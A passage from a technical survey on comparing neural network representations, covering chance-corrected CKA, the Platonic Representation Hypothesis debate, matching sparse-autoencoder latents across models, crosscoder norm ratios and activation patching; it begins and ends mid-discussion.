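The last row matches the size of the running example with 300 translated prompts. At that size, a CKA of 0.9 could be no better than chance if the activations varied equally in all directions.

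When a few directions dominate, as they do in real activations, the same derivation holds if both representations have the same variances and d is replaced by an effective dimension, the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. For P and Q, which have ten directions, this is 109²/10,009, or about 1.2. With 300 prompts the chance level would be about 0.004, which is low but still above Q's score of 0.001 with unlimited prompts. Two token positions in the same layer can have quite different effective dimensions and therefore different chance levels, so their raw CKA scores are not strictly comparable.

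In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, SVCCA's chance level hardly changed with width, because their version kept a small, fixed number of dimensions. The chance level of representational similarity analysis, which correlates the rank order of all pairwise distances, stayed near zero.

### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure that depends on paired inputs. Shuffle the rows of Y so that each English prompt meets a random French one, compute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. Each shuffle destroys the pairing but leaves both representations otherwise intact, including their width and their dominant directions. Then put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the value c that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, c is the 191st of 201 scores. The calibrated score is

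s_cal = max( (s − c) / (1 − c), 0 )

A score at or below c becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. For CKA, the results closely match those of an existing correction that removes the bias analytically.

Calibration can change which position ranks as more shared. If the subject has a raw CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65, its calibrated score is 0.14. If the verb has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.30, its calibrated score is 0.43. Researchers using the same measure and data could then disagree about which position is more shared, depending on whether they report raw or calibrated scores.

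The method assumes that the prompts are exchangeable. If the 300 prompts are ten sentences on each of 30 subjects, sentences about the same subject will cluster, and shuffling individual sentences breaks up the clusters. That can make the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups in such cases.

A baseline must also disrupt whatever the measure depends on. Shuffling does not do this for the active-feature overlap at P and Q, which stays at 100% after every shuffle, so c is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A better baseline draws k of the D features at random for each language, which gives an expected overlap of k/D, or 50% for five of ten features. Drawing all ten guarantees an overlap of 100%.

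### Picking the best pair of layers

When two models have different depths, nobody knows in advance which of their layers to compare, so many papers compute the similarity for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the pairs were independent and unrelated data gave normally distributed scores, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and about 3.2 for 1,024. Deeper models would look more similar just because they have more pairs.

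Scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the effect. Gröger and colleagues prove that, even with this correlation, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most μ + 3σ√(log M), where μ is the mean of the chance scores and σ is an upper limit on their spread. They also simulated pairs of models with between 2 and 128 layers of pure noise and found that the highest CKA rose with depth.

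Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer, take the maximum over all layer pairs for each shuffle, and compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would still favour pairs that score high by chance.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections changed one of the best-known claims about shared representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the models increasingly capture the world that produced them.

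The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests three reasons why models' representations might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best representation if one exists, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events, where images and texts each record events one-to-one. In this world, certain models that learn which observations occur close together in time end up with representations whose dot products equal the observations' pointwise mutual information, plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict. It is the same for images and texts that record the same events, so a vision model and a language model would have the same dot products, apart from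 the constant. Centring removes the constant, so their linear CKA would be exactly 1.

Real captions and images don't contain exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no text conveys everything about watching a total eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys a belief in free speech. However, they found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

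Huh and colleagues used mutual k-NN in their main experiments. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar neighbourhoods. In the second experiment, they gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, and they leave open whether that indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

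Gröger and colleagues, who followed the same protocol, used 1,024 image–caption pairs and k = 10. At those settings, the overlap expected by chance for a single pair of layers is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is far above that, but it means an image and its caption share on average only 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours.

Huh and colleagues also reported that language models whose neighbourhoods were closer to those of a vision model did better at commonsense reasoning and mathematics. However, Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found that networks that generalised better were not always more aligned. They trained networks repeatedly on noisy data and measured alignment by how well nearness in one network predicted nearness in another. Alignment was lowest when the training set was just small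 enough for the network to fit exactly. Their networks were much smaller than language models, so the result doesn't contradict the correlation Huh and colleagues reported, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring performance from alignment.

### Calibration and the case for shared neighbourhoods

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–caption comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. The ratio of layer width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For isotropic activations of equal width, the formula above gives CKA a chance level of 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest.

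For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability. This correlation is the evidence for convergence, because better models should be more alike under the hypothesis.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
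| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent global convergence came mostly from model width and depth, but that the agreement about neighbours is real. They propose instead the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models are converging on which inputs are near which. They call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis because two models with the same geometry would necessarily have the same neighbours.

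All 204 pairs also scored significantly above chance on the global measures, but most of the increase in similarity with capability disappeared. That result is less exact than the table suggests. On centred data, linear CKA is identical to an older measure, the RV coefficient, but Gröger and colleagues report a different result for RV, a fall from 0.92 to 0.31. The results differ because the team calculated RV, like the Procrustes score, for only four of the vision models.

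The models agreed on which points were neighbours, but mostly not on how close those neighbours were. A version of CKA that counts only very near points gave raw scores close to 1 for every pair of models, but after calibration the scores for most pairs were indistinguishable from chance.

### Local or global, relations or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing mutual k-NN with CKA changes two things at once. Mutual k-NN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. If only one measure keeps its trend, either difference could be responsible.

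To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. Their score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with model size after calibration. Its rank correlation with mutual k-NN across the pairs was 0.968.

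They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the models. After rescaling all distances to a common unit, they multiplied each shared link by exp(−|log a − log b| / t), where a and b are its two lengths and t is a tolerance. For lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. At these tolerances, the local score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its unweighted value, and the global score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%. Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only lower a score, so it is more informative that the increase with model size also flattened at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations between inputs and much less on distances, and that the contrast between local and global matters less.

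However, their global measure may mostly reflect local structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because if that link were missing, swapping it in for a longer one would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining shared links were more numerous than expected by chance, but did not clearly increase with model size. Most of the spanning-tree evidence for global convergence is therefore evidence about single nearest neighbours.

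Shi and colleagues also dispute the evidence against global convergence because it calibrates a maximum over layers. Suppose one layer pair has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while a second has a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.44. The real maximum comes from the first pair, but the shuffled maxima come from the second. The calibrated score is then (0.50 − 0.44)/0.56, or 0.11, although the first pair alone would score 0.44. If larger models contain layers with a higher effective dimension, this penalty grows with model size and can hide a real trend.

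For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of individual models alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend with model size. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, yet in the table above it had a trend of 0.65 before calibration and none after, which suggests that much of the change came from how calibration treats the layer search.

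According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that mutual k-NN scores collapse on larger evaluation sets if k stays fixed, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change of scale, because the k nearest neighbours lie closer to each input as the set grows. When they increased k in proportion to the number of inputs, the scores stayed nearly stable in their tests with sentence encoders. Two models can therefore have similar broad neighbourhoods even when their nearest neighbours differ.

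Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these results as of early October 2026. The best-supported part of their case is now that neighbour overlap grows with capability at the scale they originally tested. Whether models also converge on distances remains open, because the answer depends on how researchers choose layers and calibrate the scores. Shi and colleagues observe that the original claim was about agreement on all distances, the most demanding standard in their classification, while neighbour overlap is among the least demanding.

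Two philosophical critiques question the inference from similar representations to a model of reality, which no similarity measure tests directly. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of input become alike, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old problem about what determines the content of a representation. If an internal state occurs in response to both horses and cows seen in the dark, correlation alone cannot establish whether it represents "horse" and is sometimes wrong, or "horse or cow in the dark" and is always right. Finding that two models have exactly the same neighbours would not answer that question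 for either model.

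## Matching single features between two dictionaries

Neighbour overlap can be measured without matching the parts of one network to the parts of another, but a claim that two networks share a particular feature requires such a match. SAE latents have no fixed order, so a researcher who wants to know whether latent 500 in one dictionary also exists in another must first decide which latent to compare it with.

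### Pairing rules

Every latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. If two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, the cosine similarity between two latents' encoder or decoder vectors measures how closely they point the same way. Neurons in different models do not correspond, so researchers can instead correlate the two latents' activations over the same tokens.

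The next step is to match latents between the dictionaries. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, even if another latent has the same match. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. The two rules can give different answers about which latents count as shared, as in this invented example with a threshold of 0.7.

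| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Latent A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

In an example where dictionaries A and B have two latents each, A1 and A2 are both similar enough to B1 to pass the threshold, but neither is similar enough to B2. Many-to-one matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so 100% of dictionary A counts as shared. In the other direction, only B1 has a match, so 50% of dictionary B counts as shared. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, but only the first pair passes the threshold, so 50% of each dictionary counts as shared. The results can differ in this way when one dictionary has a single latent for a concept that the other splits in two.

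### Two seeds on one model

Paulo and Belrose compared latents by the cosine similarity of their weights and matched them one-to-one. Their two SAEs for Pythia 160M had 32,768 latents each and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only the seed differed. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of latents were shared for Pythia 160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Many-to-one matching gave almost the same percentage, so the problem in the example above seems to have been rare.

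The threshold is far above chance. The SAEs take 768-dimensional activations as input, and if all directions were random, the best of 32,768 candidates would have a cosine of about 0.15. A latent is an "orphan" under this rule even if its best match has a cosine of 0.5, which random directions would almost never reach.

The percentage of latents that count as shared also depends on how many other runs a researcher checks. Across nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. This proportion fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

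Overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or more active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents on each token. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs trained with the activity penalty. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B therefore reflects the kind and size of SAE as well as the model.

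Some orphans are easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would activate. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and activated on characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

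### High similarity between different models

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from different models and reported high similarity. They selected pairs of latents in four steps:

1. For each latent in one SAE, find the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly. The main comparisons used 10,000 to 30,000 tokens.
2. Remove pairs whose most strongly activating tokens include punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding.
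3. Keep only pairs with at least one word in common among their top five tokens.
4. Remove many-to-one pairs.

They then compared the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which here uses distances between latents. The baseline pairs the same latents at random.

| SAEs compared | Pairs kept | SVCCA (random pairs) | RSA (random pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
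| Gemma-2-2B layer 11, Gemma-2-9B layer 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 (0.009) | 0.195 (0.0004) |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12, before and after instruction tuning | about 50% | 0.84 (0.008) | 0.25 (0.0004) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.30 | not given |

The range in the first row covers all the main experiments. The random baseline shows that the pairing is informative, but it doesn't measure how much of either dictionary has a counterpart in the other, because the filters removed latents without a convincing match. In a comparison of Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, 8,170 of 32,768 pairs passed the word filters, and 4,796 (15% of all pairs) were also one-to-one.

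Each filter can change the score considerably. For another pair of layers in the same two models, removing many-to-one pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. For two SAEs trained with different seeds on a one-layer model, removing pairs that responded to full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing pairs that responded to seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect.

Lan and colleagues suggest that punctuation causes bad pairings because activations there can carry information about the preceding words. One latent might respond to an exclamation mark after a name and another to an exclamation mark after a mention of food. Their activations could correlate even though they represent different things. That is a good reason to distrust these pairs, but it doesn't show that either latent has a better partner in the other dictionary. The filters remove pairs where the matching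 failed as well as pairs where the dictionaries really differ.

The number of pairs in a group also affects the SVCCA that random pairing produces. When latents in the two Pythia models were compared one topic at a time, random pairing gave an average SVCCA of 0.05 for 228 time-related pairs and 0.15 for 24 emotion-related pairs. The real emotion pairs scored 0.83, well above that baseline. In two Gemma models, however, 21 country-related pairs scored 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

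A second control used SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia 70M with random weights. These SAEs had very little similarity to SAEs from the trained model, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. This suggests that the similarity between trained models does not come only from patterns in the text.

### Why both results can hold

Paulo and Belrose report shared latents as a fraction of all latents in the dictionary, while Lan and colleagues score only the pairs that pass their filters. Rotating one dictionary changes the cosine similarities Paulo and Belrose use, but not the SVCCA scores Lan and colleagues use.

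Different measures can give different but correct results for how much two dictionaries share. Suppose 20% of the latents in each dictionary match exactly after a rotation, and the rest have no counterpart. If the filters keep only that 20%, SVCCA is 1. A cosine test would give 20% if the dictionaries already had the same orientation, and could give zero if they did not.

Lan and colleagues also compared seeds within one model, which makes the studies easier to compare. In the one-layer model, pairing latents by cosine gave an average cosine of 0.9 and an SVCCA of 0.92. Those SAEs used a penalty on total activity, the type that Paulo and Belrose found more stable. But for TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, SVCCA between seeds averaged only 0.376 for matching layers, even after filtering. These SAEs were trained relatively little, which may have lowered the score.

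Lan and colleagues call their result weak universality, meaning that models learn features with similar relations to each other but not necessarily the same features. They accept that many latents are specific to one SAE. The evidence for weak universality is mixed, because the Gemma pairs that scored 0.70 on SVCCA scored only 0.195 on RSA. The RSA score may be low because most latents are nearly perpendicular and so about equally far apart, which makes the rank order of their distances easy to disturb.

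### Training one dictionary for several models

Another approach avoids matching by training one dictionary for all the models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the latents are shared, so latent 500 is the same latent in every model. Thasarathan and colleagues introduced one such dictionary, the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), in 2025. Each training step uses the encoder of one randomly chosen model to produce the latent activations, and every model's decoder then reconstructs its own model's activations from them.

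This does not force the models to activate the same latents when each uses its own encoder. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds that constraint by summing all the models' encoder outputs for each latent and selecting the k latents with the highest totals. Every model must use those latents, but each keeps its own activation values. Training also requires each model's values to reconstruct the other models' activations.

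SPARC reached an IoU of 0.80 for concept alignment on image data, compared with 0.22 for USAE. The test used two image encoders and a text encoder. When each encoder selected its own latents, 48.8% of latents were active in only two of the three. When the encoders selected latents jointly, 84.4% were active in all three and the rest were active in none. Much of this improvement follows directly from applying the selection rule to all the encoders at once.

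### SharedSAE and the choice of who selects

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested each model alone to see how much agreement remains without joint selection. They trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time, on four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models split text into different tokens, so the team compared activations only at points where all four had just finished the same stretch of text.

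SharedSAE uses joint selection on half of its training steps. On the other half, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four, which prepares each model to work alone. Joint selection rescales each model's encoder outputs before adding them. Without rescaling, Gemma's much larger activations accounted for 93% of the total, so Gemma effectively selected the latents for every model.

Ognev and colleagues separate three criteria for sharedness:

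- **Selection:** the models activate the same latents on the same text.
- **Magnitude:** a latent's activations in different models correlate.
- **Meaning:** a description of a latent in one model also fits it in the others.

When each model chose its own 128 latents for each token, all four chose the same 59 on average with SharedSAE and the same 49 with SPARC, compared with about 3 expected by chance. A latent's top-50 overlap is how many of the 50 tokens that activate it most are the same in two models. The table gives medians over latents.

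| Method | Correlation, joint selection | Correlation, solo selection | Top-50 overlap, joint | Top-50 overlap, solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 | 34 | 0 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| USAE | – | 0.000 | – | 28 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.428 | – | 13.5 |

With the same dictionaries and models, SPARC ranks slightly above SharedSAE under joint selection and far below it under solo selection. For comparison, two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model with different seeds had a median correlation of 0.770 after matching, about the same as SharedSAE achieved between different models.

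The solo comparison favours SharedSAE because SharedSAE's training includes solo selection and SPARC's does not. SharedSAE was also trained for 62 epochs, while the per-latent results for SPARC come from a version trained for 8. More training may not have helped SPARC much, since even after 64 epochs it explained only 25% of the variance in Gemma's activations under solo selection.

### How joint selection builds in agreement

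Joint selection can produce a high correlation between activations whose magnitudes are unrelated. Suppose it activates a latent on a proportion p of tokens, always the same tokens in both models. When the latent is active, its activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ in each model, but the two values are independent. On all other tokens both are zero. The covariance is then p(1 − p)μ² and each variance is p(1 − p)μ² + pσ², so

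correlation = (1 − p)μ² / ((1 − p)μ² + σ²)

With 128 of 32,768 latents active, p is 0.004 on average. If σ is half of μ, the correlation is 0.80. If σ is a quarter of μ, it is 0.94, slightly above SPARC's median. The correlation comes entirely from the zeros, which the selection rule places on the same tokens in both models.

Solo selection removes this guarantee, but the correlation still includes zeros. SharedSAE's 0.785 therefore partly measures whether two models activate a latent on the same tokens, as the selection criterion also does. Ognev and colleagues keep the zeros deliberately, because a latent active in only one model is a real disagreement.

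Their permutation test gave a chance correlation of about zero, but it cannot isolate the part of the correlation that comes from joint selection, because pairing a latent in one model with a different latent in another also breaks up the joint selection. Keeping the pairs and shuffling only the non-zero activations would separate the effect of joint selection from the rest of the correlation.

Decoder vectors provide evidence that does not depend on selection. Their SVCCA similarity between models was 0.34, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. This suggests some real correspondence, but Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker evidence than agreement in selection.

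### Why SPARC's median overlap is zero

SPARC's four models agreed on 49 of 128 latents per token, even though their median top-50 overlap was zero. These results differ because the models use very different numbers of latents. When selecting alone, Gemma used 7,719 latents over the whole test set and OLMo used 31,097. Joint selection used only 7,599, nearly the same ones that Gemma used alone.

A latent enters the overlap calculation for two models only if both use it often enough. For pairs that include Gemma, this leaves about 7,000 heavily used latents, and the median overlaps are 32 to 34. For the other three pairs, it leaves 15,000 to 28,000 latents, most of them rarely active, and the medians are all zero. These three pairs contribute 73% of the measurements, so they determine the overall median.

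SPARC's models therefore agree on about a quarter of the dictionary and show no measurable agreement on individual latents in the rest. SharedSAE avoids this limitation because each of its models uses between 24,000 and 25,000 latents.

When Ognev and colleagues limited every method to its 13,065 most-used latents, SPARC's median overlap rose from 0 to 19, compared with 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for USAE and 13 for the separately trained SAEs. Changing only the set of latents moved SPARC from last place to third.

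### Shared meaning and model-specific latents

To test meaning, Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents from examples that activated them, then scored each description in all four models. One score, clarity, measures how specific and unambiguous a description is. Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 on clarity in one model averaged 0.85 across all four. Only 17.2% of the results came from descriptions that passed this filter, so the finding applies to a selected minority, as with the pairs kept by Lan and colleagues.

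One clear match is a rare latent, active on about 50 of every 100,000 tokens, whose 15 strongest activations were on the same occurrences of the word "free" in all four models. The effects of intervening on a latent matched less well across models, so latents with the same description can have different effects.

Whether a latent appears specific to one model can depend on how much text researchers use. Of the 1,397 latents that appeared specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 305 still did in a sample of 100,000. Another 497 turned out to be shared, and most of the rest fell below the minimum level of use. A further test without any selection found 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, that clearly responded in only one model.

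### Crosscoders and the norm ratio

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, are commonly used to find model-specific latents, especially when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder takes both models' activations as input and gives each latent a single activation value, f, which it multiplies by a separate decoder vector for each model. Since f is the same for both models, researchers compare the decoder vectors to decide which latents are shared.

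The usual test compares the lengths, or norms, of the two decoder vectors. For a base model and its chat-tuned version, it is

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖**d**_chat‖ − ‖**d**_base‖) / max(‖**d**_chat‖, ‖**d**_base‖))

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. They leave latents with other values of Δ unlabeled. Under these thresholds, the shorter of a latent's two vectors is at least 80% as long as the longer one if the latent is shared, and at most 20% as long if it is base-only or chat-only.

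This definition ignores direction. If the two decoder vectors are equally long but perpendicular, Δ is 0.5 and the latent counts as shared, although it would fail a cosine test. Unlike CKA, the norm ratio also depends on the overall scale of each model's activations. If chat-tuning made every activation 1.5 times as large and changed nothing else, Δ would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and no latent would count as shared. Minder and colleagues did observe larger activations in the chat model, which shifted the distribution of Δ upwards.

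The standard crosscoder can also label shared features as chat-only because its training loss includes a penalty proportional to f(‖**d**_base‖ + ‖**d**_chat‖), which causes two kinds of error.

**Complete Shrinkage** occurs when the penalty reduces a weak decoder vector to zero. As a simplified example, suppose a latent should contribute 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. If c is the true contribution and λ is the penalty weight, training the crosscoder gives the contribution u that minimises (c − u)² + λu. The solution is u = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the contributions become 0.7 and 0. Δ is then 1 instead of 0.85, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the base model also has the feature.

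**Latent Decoupling** occurs when the crosscoder represents one shared feature with separate latents. If all decoder vectors have length 1, a shared latent with activation f has a penalty of 2f. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are both active at f have the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

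Latent Scaling detects two errors, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, that can make a crosscoder latent look chat-only when the base model also has it. It finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations, and divides it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Fitting the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals Complete Shrinkage, and fitting the reconstruction reveals Latent Decoupling.

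In a standard crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 latents counted as chat-only by the norm ratio, but most of them failed the Latent Scaling test. The norm ratios still formed three apparently clean groups, and Minder and colleagues attribute this separation to the loss function. A gap between groups therefore does not prove that the groups reflect a real difference between the models.

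The proposed remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch of inputs. Nothing then pushes weak decoder vectors towards zero, and representing one feature with two latents uses two of the limited number of activations kept. With this change, most chat-only latents passed the test, and the norm ratio also identified the latents with more effect on the chat model's output, which it had not done with the penalty.

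Minder and colleagues mainly tested the middle layers of small models and studied chat-only features much more closely than shared ones. Crosscoders also cannot show whether chat-tuning created a feature or made an existing one active in new contexts.

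## Exchangeability: what patching counts as shared

Cosine thresholds, neighbour lists and CKA all compare activations with each other. Patching tests whether one activation can replace another. By this standard, two activations are shared for a task if swapping them leaves the model's output nearly unchanged, however different the activations are.

### How a patch works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

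1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, here the landmark.
2. Choose an activation to replace, such as the output of one MLP block at one position.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, called the source, and save that activation.
4. Run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite the activation with the saved one. Every later layer then works with a mixture of the two runs.
5. Compare the output with that of the unpatched run.

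A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often summarise the output as a logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale this number. They call the prompt with the answer of interest "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted", and they copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one:

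effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 4 for the Colosseum prompt and −4 for the Louvre prompt. If a patch from the Colosseum run raises the Louvre run from −4 to 2, its effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

This formula measures how much of the difference between two prompts an activation carries. A test of sharing between English and French needs a source prompt with the same answer as the prompt being patched. The denominator is then close to zero, so the formula no longer gives a meaningful value. One solution is to patch the English Colosseum run twice, once from its French translation and once from the English Louvre prompt, and divide both changes by the gap of 8 between the two English runs. The logit differences in this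 example are invented.

| Position | LD after patch from translation | Change ÷ 8 | LD after patch from Louvre prompt | Change ÷ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 3.8 | 0.03 | −3.0 | 0.88 |
| Verb | 4.0 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 0.00 |
| Last token | 1.0 | 0.38 | −3.6 | 0.95 |

The activation at the subject affects the answer, and the French version works almost as well as the English one. The activation at the last token also affects the answer, but there the French version is a poor substitute. The verb scores best when exchanged with French, but only because this output does not depend on the verb. A patch from a prompt with a different answer is therefore a necessary control. Without it, positions that don't affect the answer could appear to be the most shared.

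### Positions P and Q

The constructed positions P and Q show how much an exchange result depends on the task. English and French share only the large direction (variance 100) at P, and only the nine small ones (variance about 1) at Q. If the later layers compute the output as a weighted sum of the activation's values along the ten directions (a linear readout), replacing an English activation **x** with its French counterpart **y** changes the output by **w** · (**y** − **x**), where **w** holds the weights.

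A shared direction adds nothing to this change. An unshared direction with variance σ² and weight w adds 2w²σ² to the expected squared change, because the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of each. Dividing the total by the output's variance gives the following scores, where lower means more exchangeable.

| What the readout uses | P | Q | More exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
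| Large direction only | 0 | 2 | P |
| One small direction only | 2 | 0 | Q |
| All ten, weights proportional to standard deviation | 0.002 | 1.998 | P |
| All ten, equal weights | 0.17 | 1.83 | P |
| All ten, weights inversely proportional to standard deviation | 1.80 | 0.20 | Q |

A score of 2 is also the chance level, since an activation from an unrelated prompt would score just as badly. Every row uses the same activations and the same swap, so which position ranks first depends only on the task.

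If we subtract half of each score from 1, the third row becomes 0.999 and 0.001, the CKA scores of P and Q, and the last row becomes 0.10 and 0.90, their mean canonical correlations. These matches are exact because every direction in the example is either fully shared or unrelated. In this example, ranking positions by CKA amounts to assuming a task that relies most on the directions that vary most, while ranking them by mean canonical correlation amounts to assuming one that compensates for scale.

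Patching and CKA are also invariant to different transformations. Rotating only the French activations leaves CKA unchanged, but it can make an exchange fail because the later layers' weights still match the original directions. Stretching the low-variance directions changes CKA, but the exchange scores stay the same if the next layer's weights shrink to compensate.

### Restoring a behaviour and removing it

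Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, warn that the two tests are not symmetric.

A component can have a full effect when it is restored and none when it is corrupted, or the reverse. In the simplest example, two components, A and B, feed a third. If the third component needs both inputs, restoring A in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If the third component needs only one input, restoring A is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting A does no harm because B is still clean.

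Real models contain something like the second arrangement. When researchers disable certain attention heads, other heads partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads restored about 70% of the lost contribution. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to a logit difference and has such backups, while head B adds 0.5 and has none. Removing A lowers the logit difference by 0.3, and removing B lowers it by 0.5. B then ranks as more important, although A contributes twice as much when both are intact.

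Restoring activations has its own bias towards later layers. An activation saved from a clean run already reflects the earlier computation that produced it, so restoring one late component can be enough to recover the answer, even though the earlier components it depends on are also part of the mechanism.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper split between sufficiency and necessity. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ranked the right name above the wrong one in 86.7% of prompts when all but three of its connections were set to zero. Those three form a single chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head in a late layer, and then to the output.

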